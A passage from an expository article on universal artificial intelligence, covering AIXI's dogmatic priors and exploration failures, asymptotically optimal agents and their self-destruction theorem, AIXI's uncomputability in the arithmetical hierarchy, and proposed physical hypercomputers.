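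Ordinary programs can come as close to AIXI's score as we like. A program could store what AIXI would do for the first few hundred steps and do anything afterwards, since discounting means later rewards add almost nothing to the score. With α = 0.99, a table for 459 steps would come within 0.01 of the top score. But this isn't practical, because even with only two possible percepts the table would need more than 2⁴⁵⁸ entries, and someone would first have to know AIXI's actions.

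### When AIXI stops learning

Leike and Hutter report that Laurent Orseau, in papers of 2010 and 2013, showed that AIXI never becomes optimal in some computable environments. It can fail because it stops exploring too early. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, illustrate this with a simplified version of the agent.

One action always gives a reward of 0.5, and the other gives 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on. The agent starts with a probability of ½ that this step never comes and spreads the other ½ over all possible steps, with more on the early ones. Its discount factor is 0.9. At the start, trying the second action once raises the agent's expected value from 0.5 to 0.5875, so it should explore. But if it tries at step 100 and gets nothing, its probability that the second action will never give a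 reward rises to 102/103. From then on, another try is worth at most about 0.455, compared with 0.5 for the safe action, so the agent stays with the safe action. If the second action starts giving 1 at step 200, the agent will keep getting 0.5 per step forever when it could have had 1.

Given the agent's beliefs, this decision is right, because the expected gain from another try is too small. But the decision depends on the prior, which the agent never corrects because it gathers no more evidence about the second action.

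### A prior that threatens ruin

For any computable policy, however foolish, Leike and Hutter constructed a universal prior that makes AIXI follow that policy as long as it brings in some reward. They call this a *dogmatic prior*.

Take the policy "do nothing". Build an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent does nothing. If the agent ever does anything else, ν gives a reward of 0 from that step on. A program can check whether the agent has followed a computable policy, so ν belongs to AIXI's class of environments. Now choose a small number ε, such as 0.01, and form a new mixture:

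ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

This is still a universal mixture, because every environment in the class keeps some positive weight. Some universal machine produces it.

While the agent does nothing, ν and ξ make identical predictions, so no observation changes their relative weights, and ν keeps 1/(1 + ε) of the total, or about 99%. If the agent acts, it expects no reward with that probability. Even with the best possible outcome in the remaining 1%, acting is worth at most ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.0099. If doing nothing has an expected value of 0.2, the agent will do nothing. It would act only if the expected value of doing nothing fell to around 0.01.

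The agent could learn that the threat is empty by taking a single action, but the threat deters it from trying. In Leike and Hutter's example, an agent predicts bits and earns 1 for each correct guess. With a suitable dogmatic prior, AIXI will follow a policy that gets only every third bit right, although random guessing would get half right. When choosing between slot machines, it can stay forever on any machine that pays something.

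The choice of universal machine therefore matters far more for AIXI than for Solomonoff's predictor. With ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine can run the original machine's programs with seven extra bits. A predictor using it would do almost as well as one using the original, since the change adds less than 3 to the upper bound on total squared error, but an agent using it may do nothing forever. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI can have no invariance theorem like the one for Kolmogorov complexity. Genewein and colleagues write that the choice of machine is often considered irrelevant in the limit, though it may matter in practice. That is true of prediction, but the dogmatic prior shows that the choice can still affect an agent's actions in the limit.

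One could try to exclude such priors by allowing only the natural machines that Rathmanner and Hutter proposed for prediction, which have short interpreters. This works against another of Leike and Hutter's constructions, the *indifference prior*, for an agent with a fixed lifetime of m steps. Each program on that machine begins with m random bits that scramble the agent's first m actions. Averaged over all the scrambles, every action leads to the same expected percepts, so the agent has no reason to prefer one policy to another. The machine has no program of m bits or fewer, so it is easy to recognise as unnatural if m is large. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds that the result no longer holds if the agent's horizon grows while the machine stays the same.

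A dogmatic machine for a simple policy is harder to exclude. Besides a part of fixed length, the interpreter that runs it on the original machine only has to contain descriptions of the policy and the number ε, and for "do nothing" both are short. The choice of reference machine also remains open. Leike and Hutter mention that Markus Müller tried in 2010 to find the most natural machines by seeing how easily universal machines can simulate one another, but the distribution he was looking for turned out not to exist.

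All these machines are artificial, and their existence doesn't show that AIXI would behave foolishly on an ordinary one. But without further assumptions about the machine, nobody can guarantee that it would behave well.

### What happens to the older claims of optimality

Hutter proved that AIXI is *Pareto optimal*, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. He called this a necessary condition for an optimal agent, but Leike and Hutter later proved that every policy is Pareto optimal.

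Every policy π is Pareto optimal, because no challenger can do at least as well as π in every environment and better in at least one. Such a challenger would have to act differently from π after some history that both can reach. Some environment reproduces this history and then gives reward 1 forever if the agent acts as π does, and 0 forever if it doesn't. This environment is computable, so it is in the class, and the challenger does worse than π there. Even an agent that does nothing or acts at random is therefore Pareto optimal.

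The Legg–Hutter score has a different problem. It ranks policies for a fixed universal machine, but another machine can give nearly the opposite ranking. If we build AIXI with a dogmatic prior for a terrible policy, its score on the original measure can be arbitrarily close to the minimum. We can also keep the original AIXI and change the measure, putting nearly all the weight on an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to hell and any other first action leads to heaven. AIXI then scores almost 0, while many other policies score almost 1. Every computable policy, including "do nothing", scores arbitrarily close to the maximum under some choice of universal machine.

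Leike and Hutter concluded that AIXI had no remaining optimality result that was both nontrivial and independent of the choice of machine. They accept that AIXI may still serve as a gold standard for AI, but only relative to that choice. This weakens any argument that AIXI must be the most intelligent agent because it scores highest, since the score uses the same prior as AIXI.

### Adding exploration

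A different standard is whether an agent eventually learns to act well from wherever it has ended up. Its shortfall at any point is the best expected reward any policy could get from there, minus the agent's own expected reward. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if this shortfall shrinks to zero in every environment of the class. The strong version requires the shortfall itself to go to zero with probability one, while the weak version requires this only of its average over time. A third version, optimality in mean, requires the expected shortfall to go to zero.

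AIXI does not meet this standard, but some agents that explore more do. One uses *Thompson sampling*, a method from 1933 for choosing between slot machines. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (Leike, Lattimore and colleagues, 2016) extended it to very general environments. The agent draws one environment at random, according to its current probabilities. For a full effective horizon, it acts as if that environment were the true one, then draws again.

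In the earlier example, where the untried action pays with probability 0.1, such an agent has a 10% chance of trying the action at each draw. It therefore learns whether the action pays after about ten draws on average, even if a planner would not have considered the action worth trying. The method works because the probability of the true environment never falls to zero, so the agent keeps drawing it. If the agent draws an environment that is too optimistic, it acts on that environment and discovers the error. A dogmatic prior cannot trap this agent permanently, because the agent eventually draws an environment without the threat, acts accordingly, and discovers that no punishment follows.

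Leike and colleagues proved that Thompson sampling is optimal in mean. It is not strongly optimal, because in some environments the agent never stops running tests that lose reward, though it runs them less and less often.

Thompson sampling can also lose a lot of reward. Suppose there are 101 slot machines. The first pays 0.999 every time, one of the others pays 1, and the rest pay nothing. An agent that plans as AIXI does stays with the first machine and, over 100 steps, loses only 0.1 compared with always playing the best one. Thompson sampling tries the other machines until it finds the one that pays 1, which takes about 50 attempts on average and loses about 50 in reward.

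Another repair, an agent called BayesExp, adds exploration directly. It starts a burst of exploration whenever the amount it expects to learn exceeds a threshold that falls over time. During a burst, it ignores reward and acts to learn as much as possible. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal whichever universal machine it uses.

Occasional random actions, though common in practice, are not enough in such general environments. Cohen and colleagues explain that an agent that acts randomly with probability 1/t at step t may never discover something visible only at very rare moments.

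*A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (2019) presents an agent, Inq, that achieves strong asymptotic optimality in all computable environments. Leike and Hutter's 2015 paper had listed this as impossible, but the proof it relied on applied only to agents that never act randomly. Inq explores with a probability that rises with the amount it expects to learn. The proof for Inq requires a bounded horizon, and the 2019 paper leaves open whether a more farsighted agent could do the same.

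All these agents plan with an explicit model of the environment. Kim and Lee (2026) showed in *A Model-Free Universal AI* that such a model isn't essential. Their agent, AIQI, uses universal induction to predict only how much reward will follow an action. They proved that if the truth is among the agent's hypotheses, AIQI is strongly asymptotically ε-optimal, meaning that it eventually comes within ε of the best possible value.

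### Why exploring agents destroy themselves

Asymptotic optimality measures performance from wherever the agent has ended up, so it doesn't penalise irreversible mistakes. If an agent falls into a trap where every action gives zero reward, all its actions are equally good and it counts as optimal from then on. Leike and colleagues warn that an asymptotically optimal agent even has to explore traps, since any of them might contain a large reward. They also studied *regret*, which is how much less total reward an agent gets than if it had followed the best policy from the start. Thompson sampling's average regret per step goes to zero, but only if the agent can recover from its mistakes and its horizon doesn't grow too fast.

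Cohen and colleagues proved that, under one assumption, any strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability one, either be destroyed or lose the ability to destroy itself. They assume that the true environment never offers nearly maximal reward for ever, and call this assumption "No Heaven".

The first part of the proof shows that an agent that is optimal in every computable environment must repeat every computable course of action infinitely often in every recognisable situation that keeps coming up. Suppose the agent stops trying a certain course of action in such a situation after a thousand attempts. There is a computable environment that matches everything the agent has seen but gives maximal reward for ever once it makes attempt 1,001. The agent must be optimal in that environment too, so it has to make the attempt. The same argument applies to attempt 1,002 and to every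 later one.

The second part is simple probability. If some course of action has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent each time, the agent's chance of surviving 1,000 attempts is at most about 1 in 23,000, and its chance of surviving infinitely many is zero. It can avoid eventual destruction only if it stops having opportunities to destroy itself, and Cohen and colleagues call such an agent incapacitated. They argue that an advanced agent in the real world that lost every means of self-destruction would also lose much of its other ability. Their theorem holds for any event the agent could cause, so it does not need a precise definition of destruction. A slightly weaker version holds for weakly optimal agents.

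One of the three authors wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing something wonderful. A strongly asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump repeatedly.

The theorem gives no estimate of how long destruction would take. It also applies to agents that can't rule out any computable environment in advance. An agent with good prior knowledge of physics could safely ignore many strange possibilities, but it would no longer have a guarantee for every computable environment. Given the theorem, Cohen and colleagues see AIXI's habit of giving up on exploration as reasonable. This caution keeps AIXI from learning everything but may also prevent its destruction, although a bad prior can make it cautious about the wrong things.

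As an alternative, they designed an agent called Mentee, which leaves exploration to a mentor, who might be a human. Mentee lets the mentor choose the action when it expects to learn enough, and otherwise acts on its own beliefs. They proved that its performance eventually matches or exceeds the mentor's and that the probability of asking for help goes to zero. The proof requires a bounded horizon and a prior that includes the mentor's actual policy. In a simple test environment with irreversible mistakes and a weak mentor, Mentee did better than both the mentor and the existing asymptotically optimal agents.

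Mentee's guarantee is weaker than asymptotic optimality, because the agent may never discover something that the mentor never tries. Its safety also depends on the mentor. Cohen and colleagues say that if a mentor can recognise dangerous actions when the agent proposes them, it is better to let the mentor veto those actions and leave the agent otherwise free. They prefer Mentee for complex environments, where a mentor may avoid a dangerous series of actions only because it is complicated and unfamiliar, and might not recognise the danger if an agent proposed it.

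## Why no computer can run AIXI, and how uncomputable it is

Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that no computer can find AIXI's actions, whichever universal machine we use to define AIXI. No computer can finish the innermost sum in AIXI's equation, but the proof was still needed to rule out other ways of finding the actions. The paper also measures how uncomputable AIXI is. Uncomputable problems differ in difficulty, and a single halting oracle solves some of them but not others.

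### The proof that AIXI is uncomputable

Suppose a program could compute AIXI's policy. We could then write another program, an environment μ, that runs this policy at every step and compares the result with the agent's actual action. μ gives a reward of 0 at each step until the two first differ, and a reward of 1 from that step on.

If AIXI's policy is computable, then μ is too, so μ belongs to AIXI's class of environments and has some positive starting weight w. When AIXI acts in μ, it always takes the action its own policy chooses, so it gets a reward of 0 at every step.

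As the previous section explained, the value that AIXI expects from its own policy converges to the policy's true value, which is 0 here. At some point, then, AIXI must expect less than w from continuing with its policy. But a different action is worth at least w, because it earns the maximum reward from then on in the environment μ, and μ still has a weight of at least w. The evidence cannot have lowered that weight, since μ is deterministic and gives everything AIXI has seen a probability of one. The best value available to AIXI would therefore have to be both less than w and at least w, which is impossible.

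The proof works for any positive w. Even if μ has a weight of 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, AIXI's expectations eventually fall below that weight, though it takes longer. Every universal machine gives μ some positive weight, so the proof works for all of them. It uses the same trick as Putnam's argument against computable predictors.

The real AIXI avoids the trap because its policy is uncomputable. An environment built the same way from that policy would fall outside AIXI's class of environments, so AIXI's expectations would not be guaranteed to converge there.

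Leike and Hutter point out that AIXI's policy is trivially computable for any fixed lifetime. If AIXI will live for exactly 20 steps, for example, its policy is a finite table, and some program contains that table, even though nobody knows which program does. The theorem is that no single program can take any lifetime m as input and return the right policy for it. Genewein and colleagues note that the Legg–Hutter intelligence score is also uncomputable.

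### Grading questions by their quantifiers

Logicians grade uncomputable questions with the *arithmetical hierarchy*, which Stephen Kleene and Andrzej Mostowski invented independently in the 1940s. They write each question as a string of quantifiers, the phrases "there is" and "for every", followed by a condition a computer can check. The grade depends on how often the two phrases alternate.

A computer can check whether a program has stopped after k steps. Asking whether the program ever stops means asking whether there is a k for which this check succeeds, which is a Σ₁ question. Asking whether it runs for ever means asking whether the check fails for every k, which is a Π₁ question. Σ means that the string of quantifiers begins with "there is", Π means that it begins with "for every", and the subscript is the number of blocks of quantifiers.

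| Level | Form | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Σ₁ | There is a k … | Does this program ever stop? |
| Π₁ | For every k … | Does this program run for ever? |
| Σ₂ | There is a j such that for every k … | Does this program print only finitely many symbols? |
| Π₂ | For every j there is a k … | Does this program keep printing new symbols for ever? |
| Σ₃ | There is an i such that for every j there is a k … | Does this program stop on every input from some number onwards? |

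In the Π₂ example, the program keeps printing forever if, for every number of symbols j, there is a number of steps k after which it has printed j symbols.

A question is Δₙ if we can write it in both the Σₙ and the Πₙ form. An ordinary computer can settle exactly the Δ₁ questions, such as whether a number is prime. It can run two searches side by side, one that finishes if the answer is yes and one that finishes if the answer is no, so it will always get an answer.

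The question "Is the Kolmogorov complexity of this string exactly 200 bits?" is Δ₂ because it combines a Σ₁ question, whether some 200-bit program prints the string, with a Π₁ question, whether no shorter program does. Every Δₙ question is both Σₙ and Πₙ, and every Σₙ or Πₙ question is Δₙ₊₁, so each level contains the ones below it.

### Stacking oracles

Post's theorem relates this way of counting to oracles. A question is Σₙ exactly when a machine with an oracle for the Σₙ₋₁ questions can confirm every yes answer. For n = 1, the machine needs no oracle. For example, an ordinary computer can confirm that a program stops by running it.

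For n = 2, the machine has an ordinary halting oracle. Suppose it has to determine whether a program prints only finitely many symbols. It queries the oracle about whether the program ever prints a first symbol, then a second, and so on. Each of these is a halting question, because we can write a version of the program that halts only once it has printed that many symbols. If the oracle ever answers no, the printing is finite and the machine answers yes. If the program prints forever, the machine keeps querying the oracle and never gives an answer.

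To settle both cases, we need the next stronger oracle, which decides whether machines with a halting oracle halt. We will call this a second-level oracle, and the next one up a third-level oracle. By Post's theorem, a machine with a halting oracle can settle exactly the Δ₂ questions, one with a second-level oracle exactly the Δ₃ questions, and one with a third-level oracle exactly the Δ₄ questions.

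### Guesses that converge

Δ₂ is also the highest level that an ordinary computer can approach. The Δ₂ problems are the *limit computable* ones, for which a program can produce a series of guesses that converges on the right answer. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* describes them as the problems with an "anytime algorithm", which we can stop at any point to take its latest answer.

A halting oracle and a converging program can compute the same things. Suppose a calculation asks the oracle some questions and then finishes. An ordinary computer can imitate this by running each program the calculation asks about for k steps and guessing that the ones still running will never stop. A guess is wrong only if the program stops after more than k steps, so as k grows, each guess becomes right and stays right. The calculation uses only finitely many of the oracle's answers, so eventually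 all of the guesses it uses are right, and so is the result.

In the other direction, suppose a program keeps revising a yes-or-no guess that eventually settles. A machine with a halting oracle can ask whether the guess will ever change after step 1, then after step 2, and so on. Once the oracle returns no, the current guess is correct. An ordinary computer can produce the same guesses but can't tell when the last change has happened. No computable formula gives a safe waiting time for every case, because otherwise we could wait that long and the problem would be computable.

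*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of approximation. A number is *estimable* if a program can compute it to any precision we specify in advance. It is *limit computable* if a program can get arbitrarily close to it over time, but we don't know how close the program is at any given time.

Leike and Hutter grade a probability or an expected reward by how hard it is to determine whether it exceeds a given fraction. For Solomonoff's prior M(x), this question is Σ₁. Leike and Hutter (2017) explain in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* that we can run all programs in parallel and add a program's weight to the total whenever it finishes printing x. If M(x) exceeds the fraction, the total eventually exceeds it too. Predictions are Δ₂ because they are ratios of two such totals, and they remain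 Δ₂ when we rescale them to add up to one.

The prior would be harder to compute if it included only programs that keep printing forever. Deciding whether a program does so is the Π₂ example in the table, and Leike and Hutter constructed a universal machine for which the resulting prior is not limit computable.

As *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes, a computer can approximate AIXI's mixture ξ from below, but the agent that plans with it is harder to compute. Leike and Hutter argue that any ideal for a perfect agent should be limit computable, because otherwise it would be useless as a guide to practical research. That seems a fair but weak minimum, since a program whose guesses eventually converge may take longer than the age of the universe to produce its first good one.

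### Where each version of AIXI stands

Leike and Hutter graded several versions of AIXI by how uncomputable they are. After every history, an exact version takes an action with the highest expected value. An ε-optimal version always has an expected value within ε of the best possible. Versions with discounting also differ in whether they use an *iterative* or a *recursive* definition of value. The iterative definition counts only rewards in histories that go on forever, while the recursive definition counts every reward the agent receives.

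| Version of AIXI | Exact: upper bound | Exact: lower bound | ε-optimal: upper bound | ε-optimal: lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finite lifetime | Δ₃ | Σ₁-hard | Δ₂ | Σ₁-hard |
| Discounting, iterative value | Δ₄ | Π₂-hard | Δ₃ | Π₂-hard |
| Discounting, recursive value | Δ₃ | Σ₁-hard | Δ₂ | Σ₁-hard |

Every Δ in the table is an upper bound, so the problem is no harder than that level. The upper bounds hold for all universal machines, but the lower bounds hold only for machines that Leike and Hutter constructed to prove them. On such a machine, "Σ₁-hard" means we could answer any Σ₁ question, including whether a given program stops, by looking at what the agent does after a suitable history. "Π₂-hard" means the same for Π₂ questions.

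The journal paper keeps the 2015 figures but makes the recursive definition the standard one, calling it "arguably the correct one", and no longer needs a separate row for finite lifetimes. It also corrects a problem Daniel Filan pointed out in the definition of the environments and one Manlio Valenti found in the proof about iterative value. It swaps V and W, the symbols for the two kinds of value.

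### Exact ties

AIXI's choice is difficult to compute partly because two actions can be equally good. Suppose one action has an expected value of 0.50 and another 0.51. A program that keeps improving its estimates will eventually rank the better action first and keep it there. If both values are exactly 0.50, the estimates may keep overtaking each other forever, so the program may never settle on an action. Either choice would be fine, but the program can't establish that the values are tied.

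A halting oracle alone doesn't solve this. A machine with one can calculate both values with increasing precision. If the values differ, it will eventually find out which is larger, but if they are equal, it will never stop. Deciding whether this search ever ends takes a second-level oracle. This is why an exactly optimal policy can be one level above the values it depends on. When the values are Δ₂, the upper bound for the policy is Δ₃.

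An ε-optimal agent doesn't have to detect ties. With a halting oracle, it calculates the value of each action to within a small margin and takes the one that looks best. If the margin is 0.005 and the calculated values are 0.503 and 0.501, the first action may be worse than the second, but by less than 0.01. Such losses could add up over later steps, so the agent should use a smaller margin at each step, for example half the previous one, to keep the total loss below ε.

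An ordinary program can approach the same behaviour without an oracle. It keeps its current choice of action unless another action's estimated value is higher by more than, say, ε/2. Because the estimates converge, the choice can change only finitely many times. Leike and Hutter also point out that ε can shrink towards zero over the agent's life at any computable rate. The agent's expected value then converges to the best possible, so we lose very little by ignoring exact ties.

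Suppose the agent already knows the true environment, the environment is certain to continue forever, and the discount is computable. An ε-optimal policy is then fully computable, because the agent can ignore everything beyond its effective horizon and do a finite calculation for the rest. The upper bound for the exact policy is still Δ₂, because of ties between actions. The other obstacles to computing AIXI come from the mixture ξ, which includes environments that may stop.

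### Environments that end

Some programs in AIXI's class produce percepts for a while and then stop. Leike and Hutter informally describe this as the environment ending, and they leave aside the philosophical question of whether our own environment might end. The iterative and recursive definitions of value treat these programs differently.

Under the iterative definition, from Hutter's 2005 book, we add up the rewards in each possible history up to a step m, weight each total by the probability of the whole history, and take the limit of the weighted sum as m grows. A history that ends at step 10 never reaches step 1,000, so the sum for m = 1,000 leaves out its ten rewards.

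This can lead the iterative agent to choose a smaller reward over a larger one. Leike and Hutter describe an environment with two actions. One gives a reward of 1, after which the environment ends. The other gives a small reward, say 0.01, and the environment then continues for ever with rewards of 0. The agent takes the 0.01 because it in effect assumes that it will survive for ever, and so gives no value to a history that ends.

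According to Leike and Hutter, the definition arose naturally as an adaptation of the search that chess programs use. It causes no problems when the environment is certain to continue. In AIXI's class of environments, though, it means that an early reward counts only if the program that produces it keeps producing percepts forever, and whether a program does that is a Π₂ question. Looking further ahead can lower the estimated value as well as raise it, because more histories end. The values are therefore harder to compute, and the upper bounds rise to Δ₃ for the ε-optimal policy and Δ₄ for the exact one.

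The recursive definition multiplies each reward by the probability of reaching the step at which the agent receives it. Later events don't affect that reward's contribution. In the example, the first action is worth 1 and the second 0.01 (before scaling), so the agent chooses the first. If no reward is negative, looking further ahead can now only add to the total, so a computer can approximate the total from below. Dividing it by the probability of the history so far, which a computer can also approximate from below, gives a limit computable value. This brings the ε-optimal policy down to Δ₂ even with an infinite horizon.

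The condition on rewards matters when an environment may end. If an environment is certain to continue, adding a constant to every reward doesn't change which policy is best. But if it may end, the recursive definition counts the missing future as reward 0, so changing the scale from 0–1 to one that includes negative numbers could make the agent prefer an early end.

An agent with a fixed lifetime also doesn't have to look ever further ahead, because its last step never moves. That is why the first and third rows of the table are the same. More recently, *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* identified cases in which a computer can approximate the value from below. This doesn't directly improve the Δ₂ result, which needs only limit computable values.

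### What the lower bounds leave open

The Σ₁ lower bound comes from an environment that makes the agent answer halting questions. Leike and Hutter number the programs and construct an environment ν that behaves like ξ until the agent has observed some number of 1s followed by a 0. The number of 1s picks out a program, and the agent then chooses between two actions. One gives a reward of ½ forever. The other starts a search for a step at which the program halts. If the search succeeds, the agent gets a reward of 1 forever, and if it never succeeds, the agent gets no further percepts and no reward.

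They then form a new universal mixture in which ν has four times the weight of ξ:

ξ′ = ½ν + ⅛ξ.

Starting the search has a higher expected value than taking the sure ½ if the program stops, and a lower one if it doesn't. The difference is at least 1/8 either way, so even an agent that is only ε-optimal, with ε = 1/9, has to choose correctly. Anyone who could run such an agent could tell from its action whether the program stops, and so would in effect have a halting oracle. An ordinary computer is therefore not enough for this machine, but a halting oracle is.

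It is less clear whether this holds for every machine, because the earlier proof with the environment μ applies only to exact AIXI. That proof shows that an agent with a computable policy falls short of the optimal expected value by at least w, and an ε-optimal agent may fall that far short if w is smaller than ε. If ε shrinks to zero over time, the proof applies again, because ε eventually falls below w.

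The dogmatic priors in the previous section show how much can depend on the choice of universal machine. If AIXI's prior makes ruin likely enough after any departure from "do nothing", then doing nothing stays within ε of the best expected value after every history an idle agent can meet. Any computer can run that policy. It doesn't quite meet Leike and Hutter's definition of ε-optimal, which also covers histories an idle agent would never produce.

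The gap is larger for exact AIXI. Leike and Hutter say in both papers that AIXI is not limit computable, but their lower bounds prove this only for the iterative version with discounting, on a machine built for the purpose. For the recursive version, which they prefer, they show only that AIXI is Σ₁-hard, which is compatible with being limit computable. They also prove a Π₂ lower bound for exactly optimal behaviour under recursive value, but in a specially constructed environment rather than a universal mixture. That environment works by producing exact ties, and nobody has shown that ties are common enough in ξ to have the same effect.

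Leike and Hutter list as an open question whether iterative AIXI's actions tie infinitely often or only finitely often for some universal mixture. The answer would also matter for the recursive version. If ties occurred after only finitely many histories, a program could store the right actions for those histories in a table and use converging estimates for all the others, so exact AIXI on that machine would be limit computable.

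### Which oracle each version needs

For the recursive version and for a finite lifetime, one ordinary halting oracle is enough to run ε-optimal AIXI, and the upper bound for the exact agent is a second-level oracle. With the iterative definition, the upper bounds are a second-level oracle for the ε-optimal agent and a third-level oracle for the exact one. Yudkowsky's remark that AIXI needs a "high-level" halting oracle therefore fits the upper bounds for the exact agent but overstates what a nearly optimal one requires. Whether any physical device could serve as even the weakest of these oracles is a separate question.

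Upper bounds show which oracle is sufficient, but a weaker one might also be enough. A halting oracle is known to be insufficient only for the iterative agent with discounting, on the machine constructed for that proof. On that machine, even the ε-optimal agent would answer Π₂ questions, which a halting oracle alone cannot decide in general.

Adding exploration doesn't necessarily require a stronger oracle. BayesExp, which interrupts its pursuit of reward with bursts of exploration, has an upper bound of Δ₃ because it relies on exactly optimal policies. Leike and Hutter replaced these with nearly optimal ones and obtained a limit computable agent that is still weakly asymptotically optimal if its effective horizon grows slowly enough.

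### In what sense AIXI cannot be approximated

A program's guesses can converge to actions with nearly the same expected value as AIXI's, even if the actions differ whenever two options are very close in value. The lower bounds show, for only some versions of AIXI, that no program's guesses converge to its exact action after every history when a fixed rule breaks ties. The abstract of Leike and Hutter (2018), the published journal article, refers to both kinds of approximation. It makes the common claim that AIXI "cannot be approximated", adding "using finite computation", which is about exact actions. The next sentence announces limit computable ε-optimal approximations, which are about expected value.

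Neither statement implies that a program exists that takes a value of ε and eventually stops with an action guaranteed to be within ε of optimal. On the machine that makes the agent answer halting questions, no such program can exist for ε = 1/9, because it would solve the halting problem.

Suppose an agent has to act after its computer has run every candidate program of up to 100 bits for a million steps. A 20-bit program that describes the world perfectly may need one more step to reproduce the first percept. That program would have contributed nothing to the estimates so far, although its weight could be enough to reverse the choice of action. The agent would have no general way of knowing that it should wait.

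## What a hypercomputer is and whether one could exist

People use "infinite computing power" to mean three things: a finite computer of enormous size, an ordinary computer that never has to stop, and a machine that completes infinitely many steps and then gives a result. Only the third can decide whether any given program ever stops.

A computer with n bits of memory has 2ⁿ possible states. Any program that fits in that memory either stops within 2ⁿ steps or returns to an earlier state and repeats forever. A somewhat larger computer can therefore decide whether such a program stops by counting its steps. But the halting problem includes programs that keep using more memory, and no finite computer is large enough for all of them.

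An ordinary computer with unlimited time and memory can run any program, but it can't solve the halting problem. Running it forever wouldn't help, because there would be no later moment at which to read the result.

A machine that completes infinitely many steps in a finite time provides that moment. Arbital defines a hypercomputer as the machine we would need to answer a question that "can't be answered in the limit of arbitrarily large finite computers". Taken literally, this definition excludes the halting oracle, because an ordinary computer's guesses about which programs halt do converge, as the previous section explained.

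### Oracles and accelerating machines

Alan Turing introduced oracles in his doctoral work, published in 1939. *Turing or Cantor* (2026) counts his oracle machines among the first models of hypercomputation. Turing used them to study problems in logic and did not explain how an oracle might work, so his model has no physical assumptions to assess.

The accelerating machine at least has a mechanism, which is to perform each step in half the time of the one before. If the first step takes one second, the first n steps take 2 − 2^(1−n) seconds, so all the infinitely many steps fit into two seconds. To find out whether a program stops, the machine writes 0 in an output cell and starts running the program. If the program stops, the machine changes the 0 to a 1. For a program that stops at its third step, this happens shortly after 1.75 seconds. If the cell still holds a 0 after two seconds, the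 program never stops.

The cell has a definite value at two seconds because it changes at most once. If the machine flipped it at every step, the description would not determine its value then.

The machine needs unlimited speed. Its 101st step takes 2⁻¹⁰⁰ seconds, in which light travels less than a millionth of the width of a proton. A part that moved a fixed distance at each step would soon have to exceed the speed of light. The machine could shrink as it accelerates, but its parts would have to become smaller than any known particle.

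In 1989 Joel Hamkins and Jeff Kidder began to study what such a machine could do if it carried on after infinitely many steps. *Infinite Time Turing Machines* (Hamkins and Lewis, 2000) gave the full theory. After an endless run of steps, each cell of their machine contains 1 if it held a 1 infinitely often during the run, and 0 otherwise. The machine then continues and can complete many more such runs.

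With this rule, the machine can determine whether a program keeps printing symbols forever, a question that a halting oracle alone cannot always settle. Each time the program prints a symbol, the machine sets a cell to 1 and then back to 0. After the endless run, the cell contains 1 exactly if the program printed infinitely many symbols. By continuing through further endless runs, the machine can settle every question in the arithmetical hierarchy and some beyond it. Hamkins and Lewis presented the machine as a mathematical model, and a physical version would have to finish infinitely many steps and then keep computing.

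### Computing near a black hole

General relativity seems to allow infinitely many steps without an accelerating computer. Two clocks that separate and meet again can show different times, and a *Malament–Hogarth spacetime* takes this difference to an extreme. It contains a path on which a clock ticks forever, and a traveller elsewhere can reach, in a finite time, a point from which that whole path lies in the past. According to *A quantum-information-theoretic complement to a general-relativistic implementation of a beyond-Turing computer* (2014), István Németi presented the idea of a relativistic computer in a 1987 seminar. David Malament described the required kind of spacetime privately in 1988, and Mark Hogarth applied it to the theory of computation in 1992.

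Copeland and Shagrir (2019), in *The Church-Turing Thesis*, describe how the traveller would use it. The traveller writes down a 0, sends a program to an ordinary computer on the endless path, and sets off. The computer runs the program at normal speed and sends a signal only if the program stops. If a signal arrives, the traveller changes the 0 to a 1. After, say, an hour of the traveller's time, the computer's entire future is in the traveller's past, and the number correctly records whether the program ever stops. The same method settles any yes-or-no question for which an ordinary computer could confirm a yes.

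Etesi and Németi (2002), in *Non-Turing computations via Malament-Hogarth space-times*, took up the idea, and Németi's group proposed using a slowly rotating black hole, which has an outer and an inner horizon. The computer stays outside while the traveller falls through the outer horizon and reaches the inner one in a finite time. By then, light from the computer's entire endless future has reached the traveller. Németi's group argued that the traveller could survive, because the black hole's rotation would counteract the forces that would tear the traveller apart, and that the scheme does not conflict with accepted physics. Copeland and Shagrir call this claim highly controversial, though they consider relativistic machines the closest to being physically realistic.

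*Limits to Computational Acceleration Imposed by Quantum Field Theory and Quantum Gravity* (Borsten and Kim, 2026) gives the most detailed recent objection. The scheme needs a black hole that lasts forever, but black holes slowly evaporate by emitting radiation. Surrounding the black hole with radiation at its own temperature would replace what it loses, but the computer would then have to sit in this radiation for an infinite time. At any temperature above zero, it would almost certainly eventually meet a particle energetic enough to destroy it. Its expected lifetime grows exponentially with the energy it can withstand, but is always finite.

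The method fails if the computer has a finite lifetime, because a traveller who receives no signal cannot tell whether the program would run forever or the computer was destroyed before the program halted. The setup then provides only a very long ordinary computation.

Borsten and Kim also cite a proposed principle of quantum gravity under which the inner horizon would burn up anyone who tried to cross it. Mathematical results on the instability of that region support the same conclusion.

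They find a similar limit in flat spacetime, where the traveller gains computing time by accelerating away and coming back. Acceleration makes empty space appear hot. If the traveller can survive a temperature T, the ratio α of the computer's elapsed time to the traveller's satisfies

ln α ≤ πTτ,

where τ is the traveller's elapsed time and all quantities are in the natural units of physics. The bound is very loose for finite speed-ups. At room temperature it would allow α to grow by a factor of e about 10¹⁴ times in one second, although this would take an acceleration more than 10²¹ times that of gravity on Earth. But α stays finite, and the halting problem requires it to be infinite.

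These results don't prove that relativistic hypercomputers are impossible. Parts of the black hole argument rest on unproven conjectures about quantum gravity, and Borsten and Kim consider only travellers with bodies, not a mind made of pure information, which could travel as a light signal and experience no time.

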